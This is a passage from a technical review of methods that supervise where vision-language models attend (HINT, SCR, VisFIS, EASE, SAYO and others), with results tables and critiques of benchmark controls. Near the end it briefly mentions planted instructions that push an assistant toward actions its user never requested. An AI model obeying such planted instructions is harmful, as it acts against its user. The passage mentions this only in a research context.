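BCE is binary cross-entropy, P is the model's scores, and A_gt is the correct scores. With λ at 1, this is the same, apart from a factor of two, as training for a score of 0.5 on the correct answer instead of 1. It contains no information about the image. Applying it to a random 1% of the training questions gave 48.9%.

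The penalty scales all the ideal scores by the same factor, so it should not change which answer comes first in a fully trained model. It probably helps during training because it penalizes the highest-scoring answers most, and these tend to be the common ones. Shrestha and colleagues report its accuracy after eight passes through the data.

### How far the negative result goes

The breakdown by type of answer supports the regularisation account, but it also shows a difference that the overall scores hide.

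| VQA-CP test accuracy | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| SCR, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, inverted | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Penalty, no maps | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Almost the whole gain is on yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a model improves just by saying "no" less often. On the "other" questions, which ask for things such as colours, objects and sports, SCR scores 2.9 points higher with the right target than with a random one. With the random target it scores 4.4 points higher on yes/no questions, and the totals are equal. The right target therefore helped a little on the "other" questions, but mostly by avoiding a loss, since SCR's score there is only 0.8 points above UpDn and 0.2 above the penalty without maps.

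Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the models relied on the right objects when they answered correctly. They counted a correct answer as improperly grounded if the object with the largest gradient was not among the three that people found most relevant. Even with human targets, 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were improperly grounded. The test is strict because it considers only one object. With 36 objects per image, as in Wu and Mooney's set-up, an object picked at random would be among the top three about 8% of the time, so the 30% of HINT's correct answers that passed is well above chance. Both methods also did better on this measure with human targets than with the controls. The training changed the gradients in the intended direction, but the change was small and the accuracy gain didn't depend on it.

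HINT and SCR were fine-tuned only on questions with human annotations, about 9% of the data for HINT and 5% for SCR, but the tables include no UpDn model fine-tuned on those same questions without an attention loss. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answers in the subset with human attention maps are distributed more like the test answers than the rest of the training answers are. Some of the gain could therefore come from the choice of questions, which would be another explanation unrelated to the maps.

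Attention losses may still be able to teach a model to use the right evidence, since the re-test covers only two methods on one model from 2018, with few annotations and a single benchmark for changed answer statistics. Its most lasting contribution is the control, which requires little more than another training run. Researchers have since applied it to other methods, including EASE, where the control gives the reinforcement learning random targets.

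### A benchmark that rewards the opposite guess

VQA-CP is also easy to game because its test answers are roughly the inverse of its training answers. Teney and colleagues showed how much a model can gain by exploiting this alone. Three of the six authors had also re-tested HINT and SCR, so the two criticisms are not independent.

Their simplest method doesn't use the image. It counts how often each answer occurs for each type of question in training, then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to that count. If 80% of the training answers are "no" and 20% are "yes", it answers "yes" 80% of the time. This scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, higher than any published method they list. Another trick is to take an ordinary UpDn model and use its second-ranked answer instead of its first. This raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0%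 to 82.4%.

A third method, much more like those in published research, pairs training questions with the wrong images and lowers the correct answer's score for those pairs, to discourage guessing from the question. It reached 55.4% overall, above the best earlier result in the comparison (52.0%), but accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Most researchers would have missed this drop, because they usually checked ordinary performance by retraining their model on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common in that dataset, so there is little imbalance to invert.

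VQA-CP has no official validation set either, and most researchers chose their settings on the test set. Wu and Mooney's comparison of loss weights, for example, uses test accuracy. This favours whichever version reverses the training answers most strongly, even if nobody intended it. Teney and colleagues recommend also reporting the same model's accuracy on held-out training questions, and concentrating on the "other" questions, where guessing hardly works. By that standard, HINT and SCR with human targets gained only 0.3 and 0.8 points over UpDn in the re-test.

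### When human maps do help

A method called VisFIS passed the control that HINT and SCR had failed. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, use the human map for more than matching gradients. Let x_e be the image with only the important objects kept and x_u the image with only the unimportant ones; a constant vector replaces each hidden object. Besides the ordinary loss, VisFIS trains for four things:

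- **Sufficiency:** the model should give the correct answer from x_e.
- **Uncertainty:** given x_u, it should spread its probability evenly over all the answers.
- **Invariance:** the gradients on unimportant objects should be close to zero.
- **Alignment:** the gradients should match the human scores, as measured by cosine similarity.

They tested it on three datasets whose answer distributions differed between training and test, and chose their settings on separate data that resembled the training set. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-drawn shapes with exact masks for the relevant ones. GQA has questions generated from detailed annotations of photographs. VQA-HAT has the human attention maps that HINT used, and they tested only its "other" questions.

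| Test accuracy, changed answers | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random objects, no maps | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random targets | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

HINT and SCR again have no reliable advantage over training without maps. VisFIS beats the better baseline by two to five points, but this gain disappears with random targets.

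The 10.5-point gap between the right and random targets on CLEVR-XAI overstates the method's benefit. A random target does more harm in VisFIS than in HINT, because the sufficiency loss then trains the model to give the correct answer with the evidence hidden. The comparison with hiding random objects is fairer and shows a gain of 4.7 points.

On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues also trained UpDn with one objective at a time. Alignment added 4.8 points, sufficiency 4.1, invariance 2.1 and uncertainty 1.5, and all four together added 7.0. Hiding random objects, which requires no human maps, adds 2.3 points, more than half of the gain from sufficiency. The alignment result is harder to reconcile with HINT's failure. Both methods train plain gradients towards the same human scores, but cosine similarity gave 41.6% and HINT's ranking loss gave 38.0%. Whether the maps help seems to depend on the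 form of the loss or how carefully it was tuned.

A stronger model had less to gain. LXMERT, the cross-attention model, scored 73.8% on CLEVR-XAI without any maps and 74.8% with VisFIS.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether models with more human-like maps were more accurate. The correlation across models was weak (0.14). The full VisFIS model's maps agreed less with human maps than plain UpDn's did (rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29), although VisFIS was seven points more accurate. Agreement with human maps predicted accuracy only when the model's map was faithful, meaning that it identified the objects the model used. They tested faithfulness by keeping or removing the highest-ranked objects and measuring how the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful maps, the answer was correct about 90% of the time when the map closely matched the human one, and about 12.5% of the time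 when it matched worst. Among unfaithful maps, the match made no difference to accuracy. These are correlations, and an easy question could produce both a sensible map and a correct answer, but they are still evidence against judging a model by how human its maps look.

### When the evidence never reaches the model

Another reply is that the training data are flawed. HINT, SCR and VisFIS all rely on an object detector, which makes mistakes. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the detector supplied all the visual information needed for only 30% of their GQA training questions. In the rest, it had missed a relevant object or got its name or attributes wrong. The usual targets don't reflect these errors because any detected object in the right place counts as relevant, so a loss could train a model to answer "cow" from a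 box whose features describe a horse.

To repair the training data, they replaced the detector's features with ones built from word vectors for each object's name and attributes, then corrected or added the relevant objects from GQA's annotations. They left the test inputs as the detector produced them, but reported separate results for test questions whose evidence was complete. These are UpDn's accuracies on those questions, with changed answer statistics:

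| Attention loss | Uncorrected training data | Corrected data, target by location | Corrected data, target by location and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% | (same model) |
| On attention weights | 55.3% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 66.4% | 68.8% |

With uncorrected data, only VisFIS helps by more than a fraction of a point. With corrected data, every method helps, and even the direct loss on attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues and Ying and colleagues had dismissed, adds 3.7 points. The last two columns work as a mild version of the control-target test, since they use the same training images and differ only in the accuracy of the target. All four methods do better with the more accurate target, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, which is hard to explain as regularisation.

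Correcting the data alone, though, added 6.6 points, more than any attention loss contributed on top of the correction. The correction requires a full list of the objects in every training image, which few datasets have.

### Can a model pass the test without the evidence?

If a model can pass a test without looking at the relevant part of the image, its score is weak evidence that it looks there. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) state this as a logical condition that a correct answer should require both sound reasoning and grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant objects. In a good test, then, hardly any correct answers should be badly grounded.

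On VQA-CP, models often answer correctly without good grounding. UpDn gave a correct but badly grounded answer to 36% of the questions, and a correct and well-grounded one to 14%. LXMERT's figures were 40% and 11%. On two GQA tests with changed answer statistics, around two thirds of the correct answers were badly grounded. Changing the statistics removes one shortcut but leaves others. A method could therefore improve grounding without gaining any accuracy on these tests, or gain a lot of accuracy without improving grounding. This weakens the negative result of 2020 as evidence about grounding, and it weakens the original claims for HINT and SCR even more.

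Their alternative, GQA-AUG, keeps the question but changes the visual evidence. If the answer is "cat", they change the cat's features to those of a dog, a bird or another animal, so the correct answer changes too. A model that answers from the question or the background will be wrong. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% with the original features to 16.3% with the altered ones, and only 3.7% of its answers were correct but badly grounded.

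After training on corrected data, UpDn scored 64.4% on the altered questions, and LXMERT rose from 13.8% to 58.7%. The frequencies of the training answers had not changed and the models had no attention loss, so neither better guessing nor an attention loss can explain the improvement. Some of it may come from the format, since the corrected training objects and the altered test objects both have clean, annotated features. A test on edited photographs would be more convincing.

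### Looking at the right object and still guessing

A model can also look at the right object and ignore what the question asks about it. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) built such a model on purpose in *GridVQA-X*. Their images are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of the blue circle. In one training set, some red squares are not to the left of the circle, so the model has to use position. In the other, every red square is to the left of the circle, so the model can answer correctly by counting them all.

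They trained the same network, MDETR, on each set. The shortcut model scored 100% on its own kind of image and 49% on the other. It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve position, but only 8% of those that combined two positions with both colour and shape. Before learning to answer, both models had been trained to draw boxes around the objects named in the question. That training taught them where the red squares were, but it could not teach the shortcut model that "left of" mattered, because nothing in its data depended on it. An attention loss with the red squares and the circle as its target would have the same problem.

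Inspecting maps afterwards did not reliably reveal the shortcut. Belsare and colleagues applied several published explanation methods to both models and measured how much of each map fell on the objects needed for the answer. For MultiViz, which uses gradients, the share was about 0.44 for both models. For MultiSHAP, which estimates how much pairs of words and image regions contribute together, it was 0.62 for the model that used positions and 0.69 for the one that ignored them. The second model's accuracy on images where a red square stood on the wrong side of the circle did reveal the shortcut.

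## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to attend to the evidence?

Researchers built HINT, SCR and VisFIS for models that choose from a fixed list of answers. Current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with reinforcement learning on questions that a program can mark. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, often eight. The program gives a response a reward R of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. The response's advantage, as *Anchoring What Matters* (2026) defines it for the widely used DAPO algorithm, is

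$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of the eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO, the algorithm DAPO developed from, computes the advantage the same way.

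The reward depends only on the final answer. If the model read one of the two correct answers off a chart and guessed the other from the wording of the question, both responses get 1.73, and training strengthens the guessing as much as the reading. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes the same problem for reasoning in general, where every response that passes the check earns the same reward, however good or bad its steps.

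### What a model can learn without the images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the usual gain from reinforcement learning depends on the training images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on geometry problems and varied only what came with each question: the real diagram, text derived from the diagram, a plain grey canvas, or nothing. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with the diagram and 9.0% with a grey canvas instead.

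| Shown with each question in training | Gain, tested with real diagrams | Gain, tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 points | +1.9 |
| Text derived from the diagram | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +1.5 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | +1.4 |

Training on grey canvases produced about half of the full gain, provided that the model was given real diagrams in the test. The share was still about half on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer, so better answer formatting doesn't explain the result. In a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, grey canvases produced nearly four fifths of the full gain. A model can therefore need images at test time without having learned anything from images in training.

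Longer training on real diagrams even made the model worse at reading coordinates from plots. In two runs of 400 steps, in which the image encoder also changed, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Ye and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of plots, asking for the coordinate of a named point in each. A pair counted as solved only if both answers were right. The original model solved 45.5% of the pairs, and the trained models solved about 41%.

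Results on medical images are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two models after reinforcement learning, one trained on text alone and the other on images with text. Both reached 63% on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, up from 54%. The text-trained model still scored 51% when every scan was blank. Swapping the scans changed only 29% of the image-trained model's answers, compared with 43% before training.

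Reinforcement learning sometimes increases attention to the image even without an attention loss. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in four environments in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. After training, the language model's layers attended more to the image tokens, and simple classifiers could extract more information about the scene from those layers. The same kind of classifier showed little change in the image encoder. The model seems to have made better use of visual information it already had.

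A reward for correct answers can also teach a model to use the image when it can't earn the reward any other way. Ye and colleagues drew plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another, and in many pairs the two plots had different answers. Without the image, the original 7B model was right 0.3% of the time. GRPO with the usual reward for correctness and format raised its accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with 20 points, more than any plot in training. Training on grey canvases brought essentially no gain, and adding a caption that gave away the answer cut the gain by nearly two thirds.

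Few existing datasets are so strict, and building new ones for every visual skill would take a lot of work. One alternative is to create bad examples. In *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, Liu, Chen and Xiong (2026) mask the most informative patches of an image, collect the model's plausible but unsupported responses, and penalise those responses when the full image is present. The methods in the rest of this section keep the ordinary questions and use the model's attention as an extra training signal.

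### How EASE works

EASE, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds a loss on attention weights to DAPO. The loss needs boxes around the evidence, which other models supply. GPT-4.1-mini lists the smallest set of objects a person would have to check to verify the answer. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries, and Qwen3.5-27B locate each object, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejects boxes that don't help. This process produced about 128,000 annotated examples for roughly $48 in fees. Three students checked a sample of 1,000 examples and judged 95.3% of the boxes valid. The boxes never appear in the image or the prompt, so the trained model runs without them.

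EASE then turns each box into a Gaussian, centred on the box, whose standard deviation is a quarter of the box's width in one direction and a quarter of its height in the other. Along one row of a box four tokens wide, the two middle tokens get 35% of the Gaussian's weight each, the two at the edges 13% each, and the tokens just outside about 2% each. If a question needs several regions, each gets the same total weight whatever its size. A tenth of the final target is spread evenly over the whole image:

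$$T(v) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k(v) + \frac{0.1}{|V|}$$

K is the number of boxes, G_k is the Gaussian for box k, and |V| is the number of image tokens.

The model's own map comes from a single layer two thirds of the way up the language model, which is layer 24 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Hu and colleagues expect the visual information to be well processed by then, while the last layers are mostly occupied with choosing the next word. They average the attention weights over heads and rescale them to sum to one over the image, for up to 64 tokens of each response. The loss is the KL divergence from model to target, and it applies only to correct responses:

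$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \, \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{g \in C} \frac{1}{|S_g|} \sum_{t \in S_g} D_{\text{KL}}(P_{g,t} \,\|\, T)$$

C is the set of correct responses in the group, S_g is the set of sampled tokens in response g, P is the model's map for a token, and λ is 0.001. If every response is wrong, the attention loss is zero.

Despite that restriction, even the hardest questions usually received guidance. During training, 92.3% of the groups contained at least one correct response. For questions that the original model had failed in all eight attempts, 78.5% of the groups did. EASE beat DAPO by 3.4 points on those questions and by 1.6 points on the easiest ones.

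### Does it matter where the target lies?

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eleven benchmarks of perception, hallucination, mathematics and logic, with the same training data for both. These are the average scores:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.8 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 78.4 | 80.9 |

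EASE scores higher than DAPO on every benchmark with every model, and its average is 2.5 to 3.1 points higher. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains average 4.3 points on the five tests of mathematics and logic but 1.7 on the six tests of perception and hallucination, where a loss on attention should help most. This is only mildly surprising, because many of the mathematics problems depend on a diagram.

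The control targets are more informative. Hu and colleagues tested them on Qwen3-VL-4B and reported the average score across three benchmarks: V*, which asks about small details in large photographs; HallusionBench; and MMK12, a set of school problems.

| Training | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| EASE | 81.8 |
| EASE, half of the examples with slightly shifted boxes | 81.2 |
| DAPO, no attention loss | 79.6 |
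| Correct boxes, loss on wrong responses too | 78.4 |
| Correct boxes, loss on the last layer | 78.1 |
| Boxes moved off the evidence | 76.3 |
| Boxes of the same size in random places | 76.2 |

In the 2020 re-test of HINT and SCR, wrong maps worked as well as right ones. With EASE, wrong maps make the model worse than one trained with no attention loss, so EASE's gain can't come simply from adding another loss.

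The 5.6-point gap between the correct and random boxes still overstates the method's benefit, which is its 2.2-point gain over DAPO. The other 3.4 points come from random boxes making the model worse than DAPO, because each correct response then trains the model to look away from the evidence it just used. A better test would use a harmless target, such as the model's attention map from before training. If that also beat DAPO, some of the 2.2 points would come from keeping attention stable rather than from the boxes.

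Correct boxes alone aren't enough, either. The model scores below DAPO when the same targets are also applied to wrong responses, or when they are applied at the last layer. The loss is averaged over the responses it covers, so including wrong ones doesn't make it stronger overall. Hu and colleagues suggest that wrong responses connect the evidence with misleading text. Sensitivity to the choice of layer is a practical problem for using the method on another model. Since the ablations use test benchmarks, some of EASE's lead may also come from settings that happen to suit those benchmarks.

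### Hiding the evidence from the model, or from one layer

To test whether the model relies on the boxed regions, which higher scores don't show, Hu and colleagues intervened on 1,000 examples that they had kept out of training. In one test, they masked the evidence in the image. In another, they left the image unchanged but shifted the response's attention at the supervised layer from the evidence to the rest of the image. Each test had a matched control that did the same to a different part of the image.

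| Accuracy | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Evidence masked | 19.6% | 10.9% |
| Another region of the same size and shape masked | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| Question only, no image | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Attention to the evidence removed | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| The same amount of attention removed elsewhere | 77.6% | 80.5% |

Masking the evidence sharply lowers both models' accuracy, as it should, because the information is gone. DAPO still scores 19.6%, about seven points above its score with no image, so it gets some answers from the surroundings. EASE falls slightly below its own no-image score, so its training seems to have removed most of its use of context. Hu and colleagues wanted this, but it is a disadvantage when the object is blocked from view and the scene would have been a good clue.

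Removing attention at the supervised layer has a much smaller effect. EASE loses 7.9 points, compared with 1.8 in the matched control, and DAPO loses 4.2, compared with 1.4. EASE's answers therefore depend on this attention about twice as much as DAPO's do, but EASE still gets nine in ten of its correct answers without it. The evidence must also reach the answer through other layers, so a map from one layer is a poor record of what the model used. Hu and colleagues don't treat the supervised layer as a full causal account.

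They also describe cases in which the model attended to the right parts of the image but answered incorrectly. In one, a picture shows two grey boxes, one surrounded by large blue squares and the other by small ones. The model attended to the grey boxes but, because of the illusion, wrongly called one of them smaller. In another, it attended to the relevant parts of a geometry diagram but applied a false rule about angles.

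### Paying the model to attend

Ou, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Really See It*, reward attention to the evidence instead of adding a loss. They train their SAYO models with

$$r = \tanh\left(\log \frac{a}{v}\right)$$

where a is the average attention on a token inside the evidence box and v is the average on any image token. If the evidence gets three times the image's average, the reward is 0.8. If it gets exactly the average, the reward is 0, and at half the average it is −0.6. Ou and colleagues read the attention at the last layer, and only for the 30% of generated tokens at which the model was least certain what to write.

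In the main version, the only other reward is for format, so a correct answer earns nothing. It still worked better than rewarding correct answers, as these averages over nine benchmarks show:

| Reward, besides format | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6 | 50.5 |
| Correct answer | 60.9 | 53.3 |
| Attention to the evidence | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.1 |

In the main results, the Qwen model with the attention reward scores 65.7, higher than any version in this comparison, and Ou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

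I find it hard to accept Ou and colleagues' explanation that the model could already reason and only needed to see properly. On We-Math, a set of mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained twelve points, although the training data contained no mathematics. On V*, where the whole task is to find a small object, it gained one point, or two questions out of 191, and the InternVL model lost a point. The result also depends on which tokens are used to compute the reward. When all of them were used, the Qwen model averaged 60.5, no better than with a reward for correct answers. Ou and colleagues ran no control with boxes in the wrong place, so the role of location remains untested.

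They did test the link between attention and accuracy in an untrained model by scaling down its attention to the evidence. Accuracy fell from 14% to 3% when they removed that attention entirely. But the test used 100 questions, most of which the model got wrong even before the change, and it had no matched control like the one for EASE.

In another experiment, a similar reward did not improve accuracy on its own. Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026), in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, rewarded attention to any part of a physics diagram that wasn't white background. When the only other reward was for format, it left Molmo 2 at 4.5% accuracy and lowered Gemma 4 from 7.1% to 5.3%. Added to a reward for correct answers, it raised Molmo 2 from 8.5% to 9.7% and lowered Gemma 4 from 18.3% to 17.1%. They trained each version three times, and these last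 two differences were within one standard deviation. Their target is much cruder than a box around the evidence, so this doesn't refute the SAYO result, but it shows that a one-point difference between single training runs may be due to chance.

### Rewarding attention to the image as a whole

AVAR, the method of Luo and colleagues, needs no boxes, since it rewards attention anywhere in the image. The bonus for a correct response is

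$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l} \frac{\text{attention from token } t \text{ to the image in layer } l}{\text{attention from token } t \text{ to the system prompt in layer } l}$$

averaged over the response's tokens and the model's layers. The total reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.3 times this ratio, plus a small amount for format.

The ratio of attention on the image to attention on the system prompt can rise even if the model attends no more to the image. A model with 10% of its attention on the image and 5% on the system prompt scores 2. If it cuts the system prompt's share to 1% and moves the other 4% to its own earlier words, it scores 10.

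Across ten models, a similar ratio had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on problems with diagrams, which motivated AVAR. Different teams had trained those models on different data, so the models differed in many other ways. Luo and colleagues also changed the attention without training, by strengthening the image's contribution and weakening the system prompt's. Accuracy rose by one or two points in three models, which is better evidence than the correlation that attention affects accuracy, though the effect is small.

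The full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on seven benchmarks from 49.1 to 56.1, but attention accounts for only part of that gain. Fine-tuning on new reasoning examples, whose text keeps referring back to the image, raised the average to 51.0, and adding the attention losses raised it to 52.6. Reinforcement learning with the attention bonus added the last 3.5 points. Luo and colleagues report no reinforcement learning run without the bonus, so the results don't show how much of those 3.5 points comes from attention. With Llama 3.2, the new examples added 6.0 points and the attention losses added 0.8.

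*Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a more selective bonus. The method masks the evidence and finds the words of the response whose probabilities change. A correct response earns more if the model attended to the image more at those words than at the others, so the bonus doesn't reward attention to the image at words that don't depend on the evidence, such as "therefore".

### Attention as the policy

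In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever training makes more or less likely, usually the choice of the next word. Reinforced Attention Learning, by Li and colleagues, treats the attention weights as a second policy:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\hat{A}_t \cdot \text{JSD}\left(p^t_\theta \,\|\, p^t_{\text{old}}\right)\right]$$

Here p_θ is the model's current attention from token t, p_old is its attention when it wrote the response, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both attention distributions cover all earlier tokens, including the question and the model's own reasoning, so the loss isn't specific to the image. Li and colleagues take the weights from the last layer.

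With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method beat GRPO on all eight image benchmarks and six of seven video benchmarks. It scored 73.3 on V* to GRPO's 68.6, and 86.4 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, to GRPO's 81.7. But the model had scored 70.7 and 84.0 before any of this training, so roughly half of the method's lead on these two benchmarks comes from avoiding GRPO's decline. GRPO ended below the original model on six of the eight image benchmarks. These results fit a loss that mostly preserves attention which has already led to success. Li and colleagues ran no control in which, for example, the advantages of different responses were swapped before entering the attention loss, so it remains plausible that the loss simply stabilises training.

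Two results suggest that training attention can help a model find evidence. The lead over GRPO on V* grew from 1.6 points with at most 512 tokens per image to 6.3 with at most 2,048, where the extra tokens give the model more places to look. Li and colleagues also trained a 7B model to match a 32B model's attention as the 7B model wrote its own responses. Compared with matching only the larger model's word probabilities, this improved scores on seven of the eight image benchmarks and raised V* from 68.1 to 72.3. A larger model's attention can direct the smaller one to evidence it would never have attended to, which the smaller model's own past attention cannot do.

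### Attention as a guide to credit

VAttnPO, by Zheng and colleagues, uses attention only to share out credit among the words of a response. With P for the reference map from the known correct answer and Q_t for the map of generated token t, the similarity and the adjusted advantage are

$$s_t = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(Q_t \,\|\, P)}{\ln 2}, \qquad \tilde{A}_t = \hat{A} + \alpha d_t, \qquad \sum_t d_t = 0$$

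The correction d_t starts from the word's similarity minus the response's average similarity. This difference is then scaled by a position weight that rises from 0.05 at the start of the response to 1.95 at the end.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average over six image benchmarks rose from 70.97 with GRPO to 73.50. Zheng and colleagues tested what that gain depends on:

| Version | Average of six benchmarks |
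|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.97 |
| VAttnPO | 73.50 |
| Reference map from a wrong answer | 68.92 |
| Reference map with its patches shuffled | 70.46 |
| Credits shuffled among the words | 70.86 |
| Position weights only, no attention | 70.84 |
| Attention without position weights | 72.35 |

Shuffling the patches or the credits is a better control than using random boxes, because it does little harm. Both shuffled versions score within about half a point of GRPO, so nearly all of the gain depends on having the right patches in the map and crediting the right words.

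It is less certain whether the map marks the evidence. The training questions were multiple choice, so the correct answer used to make the reference map is a single letter with formatting around it. A correct response ends with the same letter, so the attention maps for its last words should resemble the reference partly because the text is the same. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found the largest difference between correct and incorrect responses at the last token. The shared text may also partly explain why a reference from a wrong answer does so much harm.

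The size of the gain is also in doubt. The gain shrinks to 0.91 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.56 on InternVL3-8B. Even on the main model, a slightly different way of making the corrections sum to zero reduces the average to 71.35.

### No attacks in any of the tests

| Method | Role of attention | Gain over the closest run without it | Control with wrong attention | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
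| EASE | Loss towards evidence boxes | 2.5 to 3.1 points | Yes | POPE, HallusionBench |
| Reinforced Attention Learning | Loss towards or away from earlier attention | 4.7 on V* | No | None |
| SAYO | Reward for attention to evidence boxes | 3.4 with Qwen, 0.8 with InternVL | No | None |
| AVAR | Losses and a reward for attention to the image | 1.6 from the losses | No | HallusionBench |
| VAttnPO | Guide to credit, no attention loss | 0.6 to 2.5 | Yes | POPE, HallusionBench |

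None of the five methods has been tested against adversarial attacks, which are perturbations computed to fool the model. Their designers tested perception, reasoning, charts, video or hallucination instead. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. HallusionBench contains visual illusions, and charts and figures edited by hand so that general knowledge gives the wrong answer. A model that answers from expectation does badly on both, so they come closest to testing robustness to changed answer statistics. EASE gained between 1.2 and 4.2 points over DAPO on HallusionBench, and VAttnPO gained 2.2 over GRPO. On POPE, the gains were 0.5 to 1.3 points.

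There is little reason to expect these methods to help against small pixel perturbations. Li and colleagues keep the image encoder frozen, so an attacked image produces the same corrupted features as it did before training, and better attention can only choose among those features. The masking experiment also suggests a possible weakness in EASE, whose answers depend more on one region than DAPO's do. This might help when the distraction is elsewhere in the image, but it also gives an attacker who can alter that region more influence over the answer.

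## Do models learn to ignore backgrounds, distracting objects and planted instructions?

Focusing on the evidence region should help a model most when the rest of the input is misleading. The misleading part may be the scenery behind a bird, a printed pattern on a robot's table, or an instruction for an assistant to do something its user never asked for. A model trained to ignore such things may still fail on distractions unlike those in its training, or it may learn to ignore something it needs.

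### Birds and their habitats

A background misleads a classifier when it is correlated with the label in training but not afterwards, which is called a spurious correlation. The usual test for this is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the background that suits their kind, while in the test set each kind appears equally often on both. A model that has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds will fail on a duck in a forest, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

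In a harder version, Waterbirds100, every training image shows the bird on its usual background, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does.

Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, an honours thesis at Brown University, gets the missing information from a vision-language model. The method, R4RR ("right for the right regions"), gives that model the word "bird" and a list of background words for water, shoreline, terrain and vegetation. The resulting map is the target. The classifier's own map is a class activation map:

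$$A(u,v) = \sum_d W_{c,d} \, F_d(u,v)$$

F_d is the d-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, and W is the final layer's weight on this feature for the correct class c. R4RR sets negative values to zero, rescales the map to between 0 and 1, applies a softmax over positions, and penalises the KL divergence from target to model.

The softmax limits how sharp the map can get. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the strongest position can have at most e, about 2.7, times the weight of the weakest. If a bird fills 10 of the 49 positions, a map with 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere has only 41% of its weight on the bird after the softmax. The loss therefore falls as the contrast between bird and background grows, but it never reaches zero.

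| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, 95% | Waterbirds100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.2% | 40.3% |
| GALS | 76.0% | 57.2% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 38.4% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 84.8% |

GALS is an earlier method that also takes its maps from a vision-language model but usually applies them to the classifier's input gradients. AFR uses no maps and instead retrains the last layer with more weight on the examples that the ordinary model gets wrong. This works very well if the training data includes some ducks on land, but it doesn't work at all if there are none. An attention loss is most useful when the training data has no such examples.

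Good maps alone weren't enough. With R4RR's maps and the GALS loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds100 was 40.9%, no better than with ordinary training. With GALS maps and R4RR's loss and schedule, it was 76.2%. The order of training also mattered. R4RR trains on labels first and adds the attention loss later. Using both losses from the start gave 63.4%, and starting with the attention loss gave 44.6%, although Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi had trained their earlier digit classifiers with the attention loss first.

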